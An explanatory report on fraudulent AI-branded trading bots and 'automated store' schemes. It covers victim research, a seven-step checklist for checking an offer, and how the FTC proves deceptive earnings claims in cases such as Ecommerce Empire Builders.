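Eddy Alexandre found many of his investors among Haitian Americans. His company, EminiFX, promised at least 5% a week from what he called a "Robo-Advisor Assisted account" and took in more than $248 million. Alexandre pleaded guilty to commodities fraud in 2023 and received a nine-year prison sentence. In a close community, a new investor often hears about the returns from a relative or someone at church who has already received a payment. That person is usually sincere, which makes the recommendation more persuasive than an advertisement.

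Churches can also be the main source of investors. In January 2024, Colorado's securities commissioner sued Eli Regalado, an online pastor, alleging that he raised roughly $3.2 million from more than 300 people, many of them Christians, for a cryptocurrency called INDXcoin. The alleged scheme involved no trading bot, but a bot seller could recruit the same way.

Complaint data probably understate losses in heavily Black and Hispanic areas. Raval found that victims there were less likely to complain.

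### Do victims know less about money?

Victims of investment fraud do not seem to know less about money than other people. In a 2006 study for the NASD Investor Education Foundation, they answered more financial-literacy questions correctly than non-victims. The researchers found the victims through law enforcement, so the results may not apply to people who never reported a loss. Some victims may also have scored higher because the fraud led them to learn about investing.

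*Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?* (2017), by Christian Leuz and four co-authors, examined the trading records of more than 110,000 customers of a German bank for purchases in 421 "pump-and-dump" schemes. In these schemes, promoters praise a stock so that they can sell their own shares at a higher price. Nearly 6% of active investors had bought into at least one, with an average loss of almost 30%. Their past trading and the makeup of their portfolios predicted participation better than demographic characteristics did. Some seem to have gambled on these stocks knowingly rather than being deceived.

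In *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (2020), Marguerite DeLiema, Doug Shadel and Karla Pak compared more than 200 victims with more than 800 other investors. The victims traded more often and were more likely to have bought investments after a sales call, an advertisement or a free-meal seminar.

Financial knowledge still helps a little. In *Financial Literacy and Fraud Detection* (2020), Christian Engels, Kamlesh Kumar and Dennis Philip found that a one-standard-deviation increase in financial knowledge raised the probability of detecting fraud by 3 percentage points. One standard deviation is a large difference, roughly that between an average person and someone more knowledgeable than 84% of the population. The findings are compatible if people who know about investing are slightly better at spotting fraud but see many more offers and have more money to put into them.

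There is much less research on people who buy businesses and courses. A 2011 FTC survey of about 3,600 US adults covered many types of fraud. It found that people who had recently suffered a serious setback, such as losing a job or a family member, were more than twice as likely as others to have been victims. The same pattern seems plausible for income schemes, since someone who has just lost a salary has an urgent reason to look for other income.

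### Does the word "AI" persuade people to invest?

The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, published the best-known experiment on AI and investment scams in 2024 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. More than 2,000 Canadians divided an imaginary $10,000 among six opportunities in a simulated social media feed. They put 22% more into fraudulent offers whose materials the researchers had improved with generative AI than into conventional scams. The experiment did not test whether people invest more when an offer is labelled as AI.

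This result suggests that AI helps scammers produce more convincing advertisements, whatever they are selling. It does not show that people will invest 22% more because a seller says AI does the trading. The participants also risked none of their own money and did not face a salesperson or weeks of messages in a group chat.

The commission came closer to testing the effect of the AI label in another experiment that year, which gave people a suggested investment mix from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human using AI. It found no discernible difference in how closely people followed the human's suggestion and the AI's.

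Studies outside investment have found mixed effects from telling people that AI is involved. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), gave people identical advice on estimates and forecasts and found that they relied on it more when they thought it came from an algorithm. Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu (2024) found that mentioning AI in a product description made people less willing to buy, especially when the purchase seemed risky. In a test of real loan sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) found that telling customers at the start that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80%. That study tested an AI salesperson, however, and people who dislike talking to a machine may still be happy to own one that earns money.

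Investors have paid more for a fashionable technology label before. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), studied 95 companies that adopted internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares outperformed by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, even when the company did little business online. "AI" may have a similar effect at the height of a boom, but the study did not measure whether such a label makes people more likely to buy a passive-income scheme.

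### Losses beyond the first payment

A buyer who uses retirement savings can lose much more than the seller receives. Americans who withdraw money from a traditional retirement account before age 59½ generally owe income tax plus an additional 10%. A buyer under that age who pays 22% income tax would have to withdraw about $80,900 to be left with the $55,000 that a Click Profit prospect was told to budget. The other $25,900 would go to tax, which the buyer would owe even if the store never opened.

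Amazon charges sellers to store goods in its warehouses and to send them back, so unsold stock adds to the bills of buyers who are already paying interest on a loan or credit card. A buyer who takes back several hundred drying racks, for example, may have nowhere to keep them and no other way to sell them.

Tax records can make a failed store look profitable. Payment companies report a store's gross sales on Form 1099-K, without subtracting fees and refunds, so the owner needs records of every cost to prove that there was no profit. The company that ran the store may hold those records. Investors in a Ponzi scheme may have paid tax for years on gains that never existed.

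US tax law lets some victims deduct their losses, and it generally treats money lost in a transaction entered into for profit more favorably than money lost to other thefts. IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025* (2026) says the latest loss figures have renewed attention to these rules, and Congress is considering bills to help victims.

In 2015, the FINRA Investor Education Foundation surveyed 600 people who said they had been victims of financial fraud. Half reported severe stress, 35% reported depression, and nearly half blamed themselves. Nearly half had indirect costs such as legal fees or late charges, and 29% of all respondents had more than $1,000 in such costs. Nine percent had declared bankruptcy. The survey had no comparison group, and some of these people may have been in financial trouble before the fraud.

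Shame can keep victims from telling the people most able to help them. Simon, who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings to a scammer, asked reporters not to publish his full name because he had not told most of his family, according to Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026). Secrecy also makes victims more vulnerable to a second scammer who offers to recover the money for a fee.

Families often get involved when the loss is large or the victim is very old. In 2024, someone other than the victim filed about 16% of the fraud reports concerning people aged 80 and over. The FTC found a median loss of $6,000 in those reports, against $1,650 for the age group as a whole. Relatives may not hear about smaller losses. In schemes that spread through a family or church, relatives may also have lost money on the victim's advice.

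## How to check an offer before paying

A buyer can do most of the useful checks in a day or two at almost no cost. The seven steps below start with arithmetic, which takes minutes, and end with the payment. A serious failure at any step is reason enough to stop.

The checks in this section all use the same invented offer as an example. The seller charges $30,000 for an "AI agent store" on Amazon and promises the buyer $5,000 a month in passive income. An AI agent will supposedly choose the products, set the prices and answer customers. The buyer also pays $10,000 for stock, and the seller keeps 30% of the profit. The salesperson says the income will start after three months.

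### Step one: turn the promise into a yearly return

The promised $5,000 a month is $60,000 a year, a 150% return on the buyer's $40,000. US shares have returned roughly 10% a year over the long run. At the promised rate, the buyer would recover the $40,000 after eight monthly payments, 11 months after buying. Monthly returns on a trading account need to be compounded into an annual rate before they can be compared with these annual returns.

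The buyer should then ask whether the $5,000 is sales or profit. If the store has a 20% margin, the buyer receives 14 cents of each dollar of sales. For the buyer's share of profit to be $5,000, the store must sell about $35,700 of goods a month. The median Click Profit store sold about $14,000 over its lifetime. If the $5,000 is sales, the buyer receives $700 a month and needs 43 months to recover the fee alone.

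A buyer can also work out what the seller gives up. A store that pays its owner $5,000 a month after a 30% split makes about $85,700 in profit a year. The seller could buy the $10,000 of stock, own the store and keep all of that profit. If it sells the store instead, it collects about $55,700 in the first full year of income, including the fee, and $25,700 a year afterward. Lack of capital would be a weak reason to sell, because one such store would earn enough to buy the next one's stock in under two months. A limit on how many stores Amazon lets one company own would be a better reason.

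Passing this arithmetic check shows only that a promise is plausible, and sellers can pass it by promising less. If the seller of the invented store promised $500 a month, the return would be 15% a year, but the store could still sell nothing. Other sellers put "up to" in front of a large number, but the FTC tells buyers to demand written proof of those figures too.

### Step two: ask for the documents the law requires

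The FTC's *Business Opportunity Rule* (2023) entitles many buyers to a one-page disclosure form, with attachments where needed.

| Subject | What the seller must provide | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The seller's name, address and phone number, the salesperson's name, and the date | The company may be only a few months old |
| Legal actions | Civil or criminal actions in the past ten years over fraud, misrepresentation, securities violations or unfair or deceptive practices, including arbitrations | A suit that alleges only breach of contract seems to fall outside this list |
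| Refunds | Whether the seller offers refunds or cancellation, and all the important terms | The terms may be almost impossible to meet |
| Earnings | A "yes" or "no" to whether the seller makes an earnings claim | A seller may tick "no" after promising income by phone |
| Earlier buyers | Names, states and phone numbers of buyers from the past three years, or of the ten nearest if there are more than ten | Some may be the seller's friends or employees |

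The legal history must cover the seller, its affiliated companies and its earlier businesses. It must also cover officers, directors, sales managers and anyone who does an officer's job without the title.

The buyer must receive the form at least seven calendar days before signing a contract or paying anything, whichever comes first. Even a small deposit counts as a payment. A salesperson who insists that the price expires tonight is therefore asking the buyer to give up a legal protection.

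A seller who makes an earnings claim must also provide a separate earnings claim statement. It must give the claim, the dates when buyers achieved those earnings, and the number and percentage of buyers who did at least as well. It must also describe any important ways those buyers differ from the prospective buyer, and offer written proof on request. Under the rule, a chart of possible results counts as an earnings claim, and so does a promise to "earn enough to buy a Porsche."

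The most useful figure in these documents is the percentage of buyers who made at least the claimed amount. The seller must calculate it from everyone who bought before the end of the period, including people whose stores closed or never opened. However, the seller chooses the period and may report sales instead of profit. Public advertisements must show the period's dates and the number and percentage of buyers who made that amount next to the claim. The FTC alleged that Passive Scaling's website, which advertised "$275,000 average profit in the first two years," omitted this information.

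The invented seller first says the rule does not apply, then emails both documents. According to the earnings claim statement, 9 of 120 buyers (7.5%) averaged at least $5,000 a month in profit from October to December 2025, a period that includes Christmas shopping. If those nine earned $5,000 a month all year and the others earned nothing, the 120 buyers would average $4,500 a year each. At that rate, recovering the $30,000 fee would take almost seven years.

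The buyer calls the ten people on the reference list. Six answer, and none has ever made $5,000 in a month. If 7.5% of buyers succeed, the chance that six typical buyers would all have failed is about 63%, so the calls are consistent with the written statement. But the salesperson said that most clients reach $5,000. If even half did, the chance of six failures would be under 2%. Both figures assume that successful buyers are as likely as others to answer the phone.

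No federal agency approves these documents before a sale, so even a complete set may contain false statements, but it gives the buyer specific claims to check. Missing documents are more informative. The FTC alleged that Click Profit routinely failed to provide the required information, and made a similar allegation against Ecommerce Empire Builders.

### Sellers the rule does not reach

A seller must give the buyer a disclosure form only if the seller promises certain kinds of help, such as finding customers or outlets. General business advice and training do not count, so a course on running AI agents may require the form only if the seller also promises to find customers. Most trading bots are sold without such a promise.

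The rule applies only if the buyer is entering a new business, so someone who already runs an online shop and buys an AI agent for it may have no right to the form. The buyer must also make a payment to the seller or an affiliate for the rule to apply. Payments for reasonable amounts of stock at genuine wholesale prices do not count. A seller could try to hide its fee in the price of the stock, but the exemption does not cover inflated prices. Most franchises are exempt because a separate rule covers them.

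The FTC proposed to narrow these gaps in January 2025, in a notice also titled *Business Opportunity Rule*. Its staff had found that sellers of e-commerce or trading coaching often structured their offers so that the rule did not obviously apply. The proposal would ban misrepresentations by these sellers and require them to keep evidence for their earnings claims, but not to provide the disclosure form. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* of August 2026 still listed the rule as a current rulemaking. The agency has said it is focusing on enforcing existing law after a period of "overactive rulemaking," so buyers cannot count on a change soon.

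A buyer whom the federal rule doesn't cover can still ask for the same information. An honest coach should be able to say how many students enrolled and what they earned, or admit to not knowing. State law may also give buyers more protection than the federal rule does.

### Step three: check registration

Anyone who offers to invest a buyer's money generally has to register with a regulator. NASAA (2025), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, advises investors to check with the regulator where they live. Sellers of stores and courses usually don't have to register with the SEC or the CFTC, though some states require business-opportunity sellers to register.

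The search tool on Investor.gov, an SEC website, covers people and firms that sell securities or give investment advice. BASIC, the free database of the National Futures Association, which handles registration for the CFTC, covers futures and currency trading. Both show disciplinary history. If a firm is missing from BASIC, the CFTC suggests asking why, because some firms are exempt. For example, a website that sells cryptocurrency for immediate delivery does not have to register with the CFTC, but it must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and often with states.

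Registration with the CFTC means that a firm's principals have gone through background checks, its address is genuine, and it must meet financial requirements and submit to examinations. It does not mean that anyone has tested the firm's trading software. The CFTC warns that registration and a clean record will not protect a customer from fraud. Phillip Williams of Backward Hat Capital, for example, was a registered adviser during much of the alleged fraud. Still, the CFTC says most scams involve unregistered people or products.

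Sellers often present an SEC filing as if it were registration. Form D, for instance, is a notice that a company is selling securities under an exemption from registration, and the SEC warns that fraudsters file it to look legitimate. Under another exemption, Regulation A, SEC staff must "qualify" an offering before the company can accept money, but this doesn't mean the SEC has approved the offering.

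Some scammers file as "exempt reporting advisers," a category for firms that advise only private funds. These firms appear in the SEC's search tool even though they are not registered, and they are not allowed to advise individuals. The SEC has brought cases against 38 entities that allegedly made false filings of this kind. Some of their websites displayed registration certificates, which the SEC never issues. IBTimes UK's *Fake SEC Credentials and AI Trading Bots Allegedly Tricked Investors* (2026) reports that Cryptoaiml and TSAI Capital, two platforms accused of using false credentials, took at least $15.3 million.

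A seller may also cite a genuine registration that belongs to somebody else. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud*, an alert from the SEC, NASAA and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, recommends comparing the seller's phone number and website with those in the firm's Form CRS, a short summary for clients. A buyer should call the number on the form instead of the one in the sales message.

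The CFTC's *RED (Registration Deficient) List* names foreign firms that appear to need registration but lack it. A listing is a warning, not a finding that the firm broke the law. Absence from the list is weak evidence that a firm is legitimate, because an operator can open a new website under a new name.

The invented seller's website has an "SEC registered" badge that links to a Form D. Investor.gov shows no registration, so the badge is false. The missing registration doesn't prove fraud, because a company that sells stores may not need to register. The Form D is still useful because it lists the company's officers.

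### Step four: search for the people as well as the brand

The buyer should search for the names of the owner, the main salesperson and every company in the contract, along with words such as "lawsuit," "fraud" and "complaint." The state's company register usually shows when the company began, and sometimes who runs it. Many county courts have free online indexes, while the federal courts' PACER system charges small fees. The FTC and SEC list their own cases for free.

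Passive Scaling claimed on its website that it had been in business for more than seven years. The company register would have shown that Bratislav Rozenfeld incorporated it in February 2021. That June, a business partner sued him and one of his earlier companies, alleging that they had falsely promised to manage Amazon stores. According to the FTC, he later failed to pay court judgments won by Passive Scaling customers. He also used the names Steven Rozenfeld and Steven Rozen, so buyers would have had to search for all three names. Some buyers dealt with a sales company called Optimyze and learned only from the contract that Passive Scaling would run their stores.

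This search can fail if the real owner is hidden. A buyer who looked up the person publicly representing Lunar might not have found the lawsuits over Steven Mayer's earlier company, Valiant. The FTC pointed out when it announced the case that the required disclosures would have revealed the connection. The disclosure form also covers arbitrations, which rarely appear in court records. If a buyer finds a relevant case that is missing from the form, the seller has made a false statement.

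A clean search shows only that there is no easily found public record against these names. The company may be too new to have been sued, or it may have paid unhappy customers to take down their reviews. A lawsuit is only an allegation, and a company with 50,000 customers will probably have several. Two fraud suits against a seller with 120 customers are a much stronger warning sign, especially if they describe the same broken promise.

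A search for the invented brand finds only praise. The company dates from March 2025. A search for the owner's name, taken from the Form D, finds two lawsuits from 2023 in which buyers of an earlier store business alleged misrepresentation. The seller ticked "no" for legal actions on the disclosure form. A careful buyer would reject the offer at this point, but the remaining steps apply to sellers with a cleaner record.

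### Step five: test the AI claim

Buyers need to know which decisions the seller's software makes, but they don't need to understand how the AI model works. The seller should be able to say whether the agent can order stock without a person's approval, what it does when a supplier raises prices, and who pays if it buys 1,000 units that don't sell. If employees make those decisions, the buyer is paying for their work, and their number and experience matter more than the software.

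The buyer should also ask what data the agent uses and who else has it. Any serious Amazon seller can buy estimates of product sales, and anyone can subscribe to a capable AI model. If the agent studies the same data for all 120 stores and recommends the same $25 product, which sells 600 units a month in total, each store sells an average of five. At a 20% margin, that makes $25 a month in profit, of which the buyer receives $17.50. An agent with exclusive data would avoid part of this problem, but the company selling it would still have to explain how it divides the best products among its clients.

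A buyer should ask for a live demonstration, pick the product category, and watch the agent choose an item, estimate its costs and explain the choice. This suggests that the software can do the task, but an employee may be doing the work out of sight, and the chosen item may not make money. Claims that involve another company are easier to test. Click Profit said it had partnerships with Nike and Disney, and a buyer could have asked those companies to confirm this.

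The best evidence is a table of results with one row for every buyer, including those whose stores closed. Each row should give the purchase date, everything the buyer paid, the store's sales and costs, the money the buyer received, and whether the store is still open. The seller can remove names. A seller of automated stores manages the buyers' accounts, so it should already have most of this information.

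The invented seller refuses, citing privacy, and instead gives an average of $2,000 a month for "active stores." When pressed, the seller says 30 stores are active. If the other 90 earn nothing, the average across all 120 is $500 a month. Neither average includes what the owners of closed stores lost.

A complete table can be fake, so the buyer should compare a few rows with what the references said. Even an accurate table shows only past results, and future results may be lower as more stores compete for the same customers.

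The FTC recommends asking what the business would sell, how shoppers would find it, what it would cost and when it would make a profit. It warns buyers not to accept "it's a turnkey system" as an answer. "The agent handles that" also leaves these questions unanswered.

### Step six: read the contract

The buyer should get the full contract before paying and check whether it includes the $5,000 promise. Many contracts state that the written terms are the whole agreement, which can make a salesperson's promises hard to enforce. The Business Opportunity Rule bars sellers from making buyers give up their right to rely on the required disclosures.

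It helps to calculate what the refund clause is worth. The invented seller advertises a "full money-back guarantee," but the contract allows a claim only after 24 months, deducts $12,000 for setup and excludes any store that Amazon has suspended. A buyer can recover at most $18,000 of the $40,000. If the buyer has a one-in-four chance of meeting the conditions and finding the company still able to pay, the guarantee is worth about $4,500.

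An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and often prevents customers from suing as a group. Many honest companies use one, so the clause alone is not a warning sign. The buyer should check where the arbitration would take place, who pays for it, and whether the company in the contract is the one that receives the money.

A non-disparagement clause is a stronger reason to reject an offer, even though the law usually makes it void. In its complaint against Ecommerce Empire Builders, the FTC alleged that the company's clause covered virtually any statement about the company. Such a clause also makes the seller's good reviews less believable, because unhappy customers may have been afraid to post reviews.

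Fair terms set out what the buyer could demand if things go wrong, but they don't guarantee that the seller will obey the contract or have the money to pay. An hour with an independent lawyer is usually worth the cost for a payment of this size.

### Step seven: consider how the money moves

US buyers can dispute a credit card charge. Bank transfers are much harder to reverse, and cryptocurrency payments usually cannot be reversed. A seller may prefer a transfer for an innocent reason, such as avoiding a 3% card fee, which would be $900 on a $30,000 purchase. It may also ask for a transfer because it can no longer take cards. According to the FTC, Rozenfeld's payment processor closed several of his accounts in 2020 and 2021 after warning him about high numbers of customer disputes.

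A seller that accepts cards may still be dishonest. The deadline to dispute a charge may pass before the buyer realizes that the store will never open, and some sellers describe the charge as payment for consulting they have already delivered.

In the invented example, the seller asks for a $3,000 deposit on the day it sends the disclosure form and offers to pay the buyer $250 from a "demonstration store" the next week. Taking the deposit that day would break the seven-day rule. The $250 payment proves almost nothing, because the seller could take it out of the deposit and still hope to collect another $27,000. A small withdrawal from a trading account is weak evidence for the same reason.

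Money that Amazon sends directly to a bank account the buyer controls is better evidence, because it shows that somebody bought from the store. But the seller may have placed the orders itself. Several months of payouts, with matching bills for stock and fees, would be much harder to fake.

### Honest sellers who fail and frauds that pass

Nobody has measured how often a procedure like this gives the wrong answer. It will reject some honest sellers. A web designer who starts selling ready-made online shops may never have heard of the Business Opportunity Rule, and a new seller has no past buyers to call and no earnings to report. The rule makes allowances for new sellers. According to the FTC's guide for sellers, a company with fewer than ten buyers lists all of them, and one that makes no earnings claim needs no earnings statement.

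If a document is missing, the buyer can point this out and see how the seller responds. An honest seller can download the standard form, fill it in and wait a week before taking payment. A false registration claim or a hidden lawsuit is reason enough to reject the offer. A seller who has no results yet can still be honest by saying so and charging much less, or by taking most of the fee from actual profits.

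Some frauds will also pass these checks. A new Ponzi scheme run by a registered adviser could promise 12% a year, pay every withdrawal and have no lawsuits against it. The checks are also not fully independent, because the disclosure form, the reference list and the table of results all come from the seller, and a dishonest seller can make them agree.

An offer that passes every check can still be a fraud, and the chance of that depends on how common fraud is among the offers a person sees. Suppose the checks reject 95% of dishonest offers and 30% of honest ones. If 90 of every 100 offers are dishonest, about 4.5 dishonest and 7 honest offers will pass, so 39% of those that pass are frauds. If only half the offers are dishonest, the share falls to about 7%. These figures are invented, but someone who finds offers through social media advertisements may be closer to the first case than the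 second. Even when an offer passes all seven checks, it is safer not to pay with retirement savings or borrowed money.

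## How regulators prove that the promise was deceptive

A regulator that wants to stop a seller has to be ready to prove a violation in court. The FTC can win by showing that the promise was likely to mislead people or that the seller had no good reason to believe it, even without proving that the seller lied.

### The three parts of the test

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is "material," meaning likely to affect their choices. Federal appeals courts use nearly the same test.

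Because a claim only has to be likely to mislead, the FTC doesn't have to find a particular person who was fooled. It considers the overall impression left by the advertisement or sales process. The word "reasonably" protects sellers from silly misreadings, such as the letter's example of a customer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. For instance, a "$10,000-a-month store" could mean sales or income, and a seller can't avoid liability by saying later that it meant sales.

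When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim. It also quotes its 1977 decision about a weight-loss product, in which it said that many people regard dieting as "bitter medicine" and are therefore drawn to promises of weight loss without dieting. Sellers of passive income schemes make much the same offer to people who need money and have no time to earn more.

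Materiality is rarely in dispute in an income case. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers, and hardly anyone would pay $45,000 for an online shop without expecting it to make money.

None of the three elements concerns the seller's intentions. A buyer loses the same amount whether the seller lied or believed in the software. Evidence of intent can still help the FTC. If an internal document shows that the seller wanted an advertisement to imply a certain income, the agency presumes that reasonable people would read the advertisement that way and that the claim mattered to them.

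Sellers sometimes answer that their claims were "puffery," exaggeration that nobody takes seriously. The FTC generally does not pursue obvious puffery, but it refused to excuse a company that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" because, alongside the company's other exaggerated claims, the phrase would make buyers more likely to believe the antenna was better than others. According to the FTC's *Deceptive or Unfair Earnings Claims* (2022), rulings in contested cases have established that claims about possible earnings are not puffery and usually imply that such earnings are typical.

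### Evidence the seller must already have

A seller also breaks the law by making a factual claim without a reasonable basis for it. The FTC reasons that a factual claim implies the seller has evidence, and that buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. The evidence must exist before the claim appears. A seller who guesses that clients will make $5,000 a month violates this requirement even if the guess turns out to be right, although the FTC says it is often inappropriate to sue over a claim that later proves true.

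How much evidence a seller needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of checking it, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. For an automated store, most of these factors favor a strict standard. A false claim can cost a buyer their retirement fund, and the seller can check the claim at little cost because it runs the stores and can look up what they earned.

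To prove that an earnings claim is false, the agency needs to know what buyers earned. The requirement also lets it prove that the claim is unsubstantiated by asking for the seller's evidence and showing that the evidence is inadequate. Growth Cave would have had trouble answering such a request because it did not track its buyers' earnings.

The FTC has to persuade a judge that the seller's evidence was too weak, even though requiring evidence may seem to make sellers prove their innocence. The requirement is harder on new businesses, which have no results to show. They can avoid the problem by making no earnings claim, but then they lose their best selling point.

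### Pictures of cash and small print

Under the Business Opportunity Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), an earnings claim can be oral, written or visual, so a seller can make one without stating it. The rule covers only claims that convey a specific level or range of sales or income, a limit the FTC Act does not have. Under the rule, a screenshot of a bank balance counts, but an image of a man fanning himself with cash may not.

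In a typical lifestyle advertisement, the seller shows an expensive car, says an online store paid for it, and offers viewers the same kind of store. A reasonable viewer would conclude that buyers have a good chance of earning that sort of money. This inference would be much weaker if the car only appeared in the background. The FTC can compare the implied promise with what buyers usually earn.

Most of the detailed guidance on such images comes from multilevel marketing. Patten (2020), writing for the consumer group Truth in Advertising, quotes warning letters in which the FTC calls claims of a "wealthy lifestyle" misleading if participants generally do not achieve it. Marinello, of an industry body called the Direct Selling Self-Regulatory Council, says pictures of mansions, private jets or exotic cars convey that a participant is likely to live lavishly. The council's guidance isn't law,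 but it uses the FTC's approach of judging the overall impression.

Testimonials can also imply that a result is likely, even if every word is true. A company with 1,000 clients could find three who made $10,000 in a month and film only those three.

Small print seldom corrects such an impression. The FTC's 1983 letter says that accurate text may not cure a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A correction on the sales call or in the contract may come too late, since a deceptive first contact can itself break the law. The usual disclaimer, "results not typical", also doesn't tell buyers what results are typical. A disclaimer such as "4 of our 200 clients earned this much" would be far more useful to buyers, but it would probably hurt sales much more.

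### The case against Ecommerce Empire Builders

The FTC sued Ecommerce Empire Builders and its owner, Peter Prusinowski, on September 18, 2024. It alleged that they had taken at least $14.3 million since 2021 by selling courses and ready-made online stores. The stores sold cheap goods that suppliers in China shipped directly to shoppers.

The company's claims were easy to document because it had published most of them. In a Facebook video from December 2023, it advertised a "10k/mo Ecom Store Built and Launched by our team" in notes beside Prusinowski's face. It also claimed that the team had already built 57 stores making $10,000 a month, 34 making $50,000 a month, and six making over $1 million a year. According to one testimonial, a couple had made $12,000 in 12 days. On a sales call, a representative said an income of around $60,000 a year "definitely would be feasible."

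To show that these claims were likely to mislead, the FTC alleged that the stores, including some the company presented as success stories, often lost money after running costs. It said the company had understated marketing costs and had not told buyers about recurring fees.

The company's own figures also suggest that $10,000 a month was not typical. It claimed 97 successful stores. If every buyer had paid $35,000, its highest price, the $14.3 million would have come from about 409 buyers, and 97 would be 24% of them. Many people paid less, which makes the number of buyers larger and the share smaller. The comparison is rough because some of the money came in after the video appeared.

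The videos targeted reasonable people with little experience, including employees with nine-to-five jobs and people whose earlier online businesses had failed. The company disclosed at the bottom of one web page, in light grey type on black, that Prusinowski's results were "not typical" and that business takes "massive and consistent effort." Elsewhere it promised a "90% hands off" income stream.

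The FTC argued that this disclaimer was too hard to find to correct the advertising, and that it amounted to admitting that the company lacked evidence for its claims. The first argument is better, because a company that says its results are not typical has conceded that most buyers should not expect them, but it could still have had records of what buyers earned.

The case for materiality is that the claims were express and concerned the reason for buying. The complaint has five counts, and the table combines the two about false income claims.

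| Claim or conduct | Evidence against it | Rule allegedly broken |
|---|---|---|
| "10k/mo Ecom Store" and similar promises | Stores often lost money after costs, and the company itself called the results untypical | Section 5 of the FTC Act, and the Business Opportunity Rule's ban on misrepresenting income |
| Earnings claims to prospective buyers | No reasonable basis, no written proof and no earnings claim statement | The Business Opportunity Rule's requirements for earnings claims |
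| Sales without the required disclosures | Prospects received no disclosure document or list of earlier buyers | The Business Opportunity Rule's disclosure requirements |
| A contract term against any statement that would "negatively comment and/or reflect on" the company | The contract itself | The Consumer Review Fairness Act |

The allegations in the last two rows would have been the easiest to prove. They depend mostly on documents, and the FTC could have won on them even if every store had made a profit.

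The main weakness of the complaint against Ecommerce Empire Builders is that it gives no figures for how stores performed. It says that stores "often" lost money and that "numerous" clients fell short of the promised sales, whereas regulators in the Click Profit case had Amazon's figures for the whole group of stores. Ecommerce Empire Builders' stores seem to have run on their own websites, so there may have been no marketplace that could supply such data.

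The court temporarily halted the business and put it under a receiver, according to the FTC. The defendants settled in May 2025, so the allegations were never tested at trial. The FTC (2025) announced a judgment of about $9.8 million, partly suspended.

### What each kind of evidence proves

To prove deception, investigators need evidence of the promise and evidence of either what buyers received or what the seller knew at the time. For example, they might pair a recording of a sales call with figures showing that the buyers' stores sold little. The table shows what each main kind of evidence helps prove.

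| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sales calls | The exact promise, including promises missing from the contract | Whether other salespeople said the same |
| Undercover purchases and inquiries | What the seller tells and delivers to an ordinary customer, and whether it is still recruiting | What most customers went on to earn |
| Buyers' sworn statements | Which claims persuaded them, what they paid, and what happened afterward | Whether their experience was typical |
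| Marketplace sales data | How all the stores performed, including those that closed | Profit, because the marketplace does not know every cost |
| Bank records | How much the seller took, who controlled it and where it went | What buyers were promised |
| Refund and complaint logs | When the seller learned of problems and whether it honored its guarantee | Whether each complaint was justified |
| Internal messages | What the people in charge knew or decided | The context, which a defendant may dispute |

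Some of this evidence is most useful against individuals. For example, bank records linked Profitable Automation to Ecom Genie. The text messages about Backward Hat Capital's monthly returns are relevant to what Phillip Williams knew.

When a case settles, the defense never gets to challenge the agency's evidence at trial, for example by cross-examining a buyer who gave up after two weeks or asking how the agency chose its witnesses. Defendants may settle because they are guilty, or because their assets are frozen and a trial would cost more than they have.

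Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, raised a different objection in a September 2024 dissent printed with the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). She argued that the agency should not use settlements to advance legal claims that a court would probably reject. Other companies read these settlements and may change their practices, so an untested theory can work like a rule that no judge has approved.

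Holyoak's objection has little force against the ordinary income cases, because courts have already ruled on the legal theory behind them. In 2012, for instance, a federal court in California granted summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in the FTC's case against John Beck Amazing Profits. The lack of an admission matters more for the facts about each new seller, which remain untested.

### Three different allegations about AI

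The FTC brought five counts against Ecommerce Empire Builders, none of which accused the company of lying about AI, although the agency announced the case as part of Operation AI Comply. Prusinowski had said that AI would write advertisements, emails and blog posts for the stores. A chatbot can do that, and the FTC did not dispute it in its complaint.

Regulators who allege that the AI does not exist have to prove a negative. Investigators can look for code, developers' contracts and software bills, and question employees, but the seller can always say that they looked in the wrong place. Sellers can also avoid the allegation easily, because someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and asks it for product ideas is using AI, however misleading the rest of the pitch is.

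If the software exists but doesn't do what the seller said, investigators need to know how it performs. They can test it, interview users or read the developers' reports. Growth Cave's GrowthBox was a fairly simple case, because users could describe the work they still had to do by hand. The substantiation requirement can make such cases easier to prove. EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) reports that the FTC accused DoNotPay of failing to test its "robot lawyer." To prove that charge, the agency doesn't have to show that the program gave bad legal advice.

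The AI hardly matters when regulators allege that buyers do not earn the promised income. The FTC alleged that "virtually none" of Ascend's clients earned what the company advertised (Mintz, 2024). That allegation does not depend on whether a language model or an employee chose Ascend's products.

The FTC usually rests its cases on the income claims, probably because it then needs no expert on machine learning and the seller can't defend itself by demonstrating a working program. Many buyers may also have cared little about how the money would be made. False earnings claims can also break the Business Opportunity Rule. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the FTC has needed a rule or statute of that kind to recover money for buyers.

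*FTC Financial Deception Enforcement and Rulemaking Post-AMG Capital* (Faye and Zhang, 2026) concludes that the agency applies its ordinary deception principles to AI claims. It notes that Click Profit's alleged statements about AI were intertwined with its earnings claims. The AI claim made the income more believable, so it can be material even if buyers had no interest in the technology.

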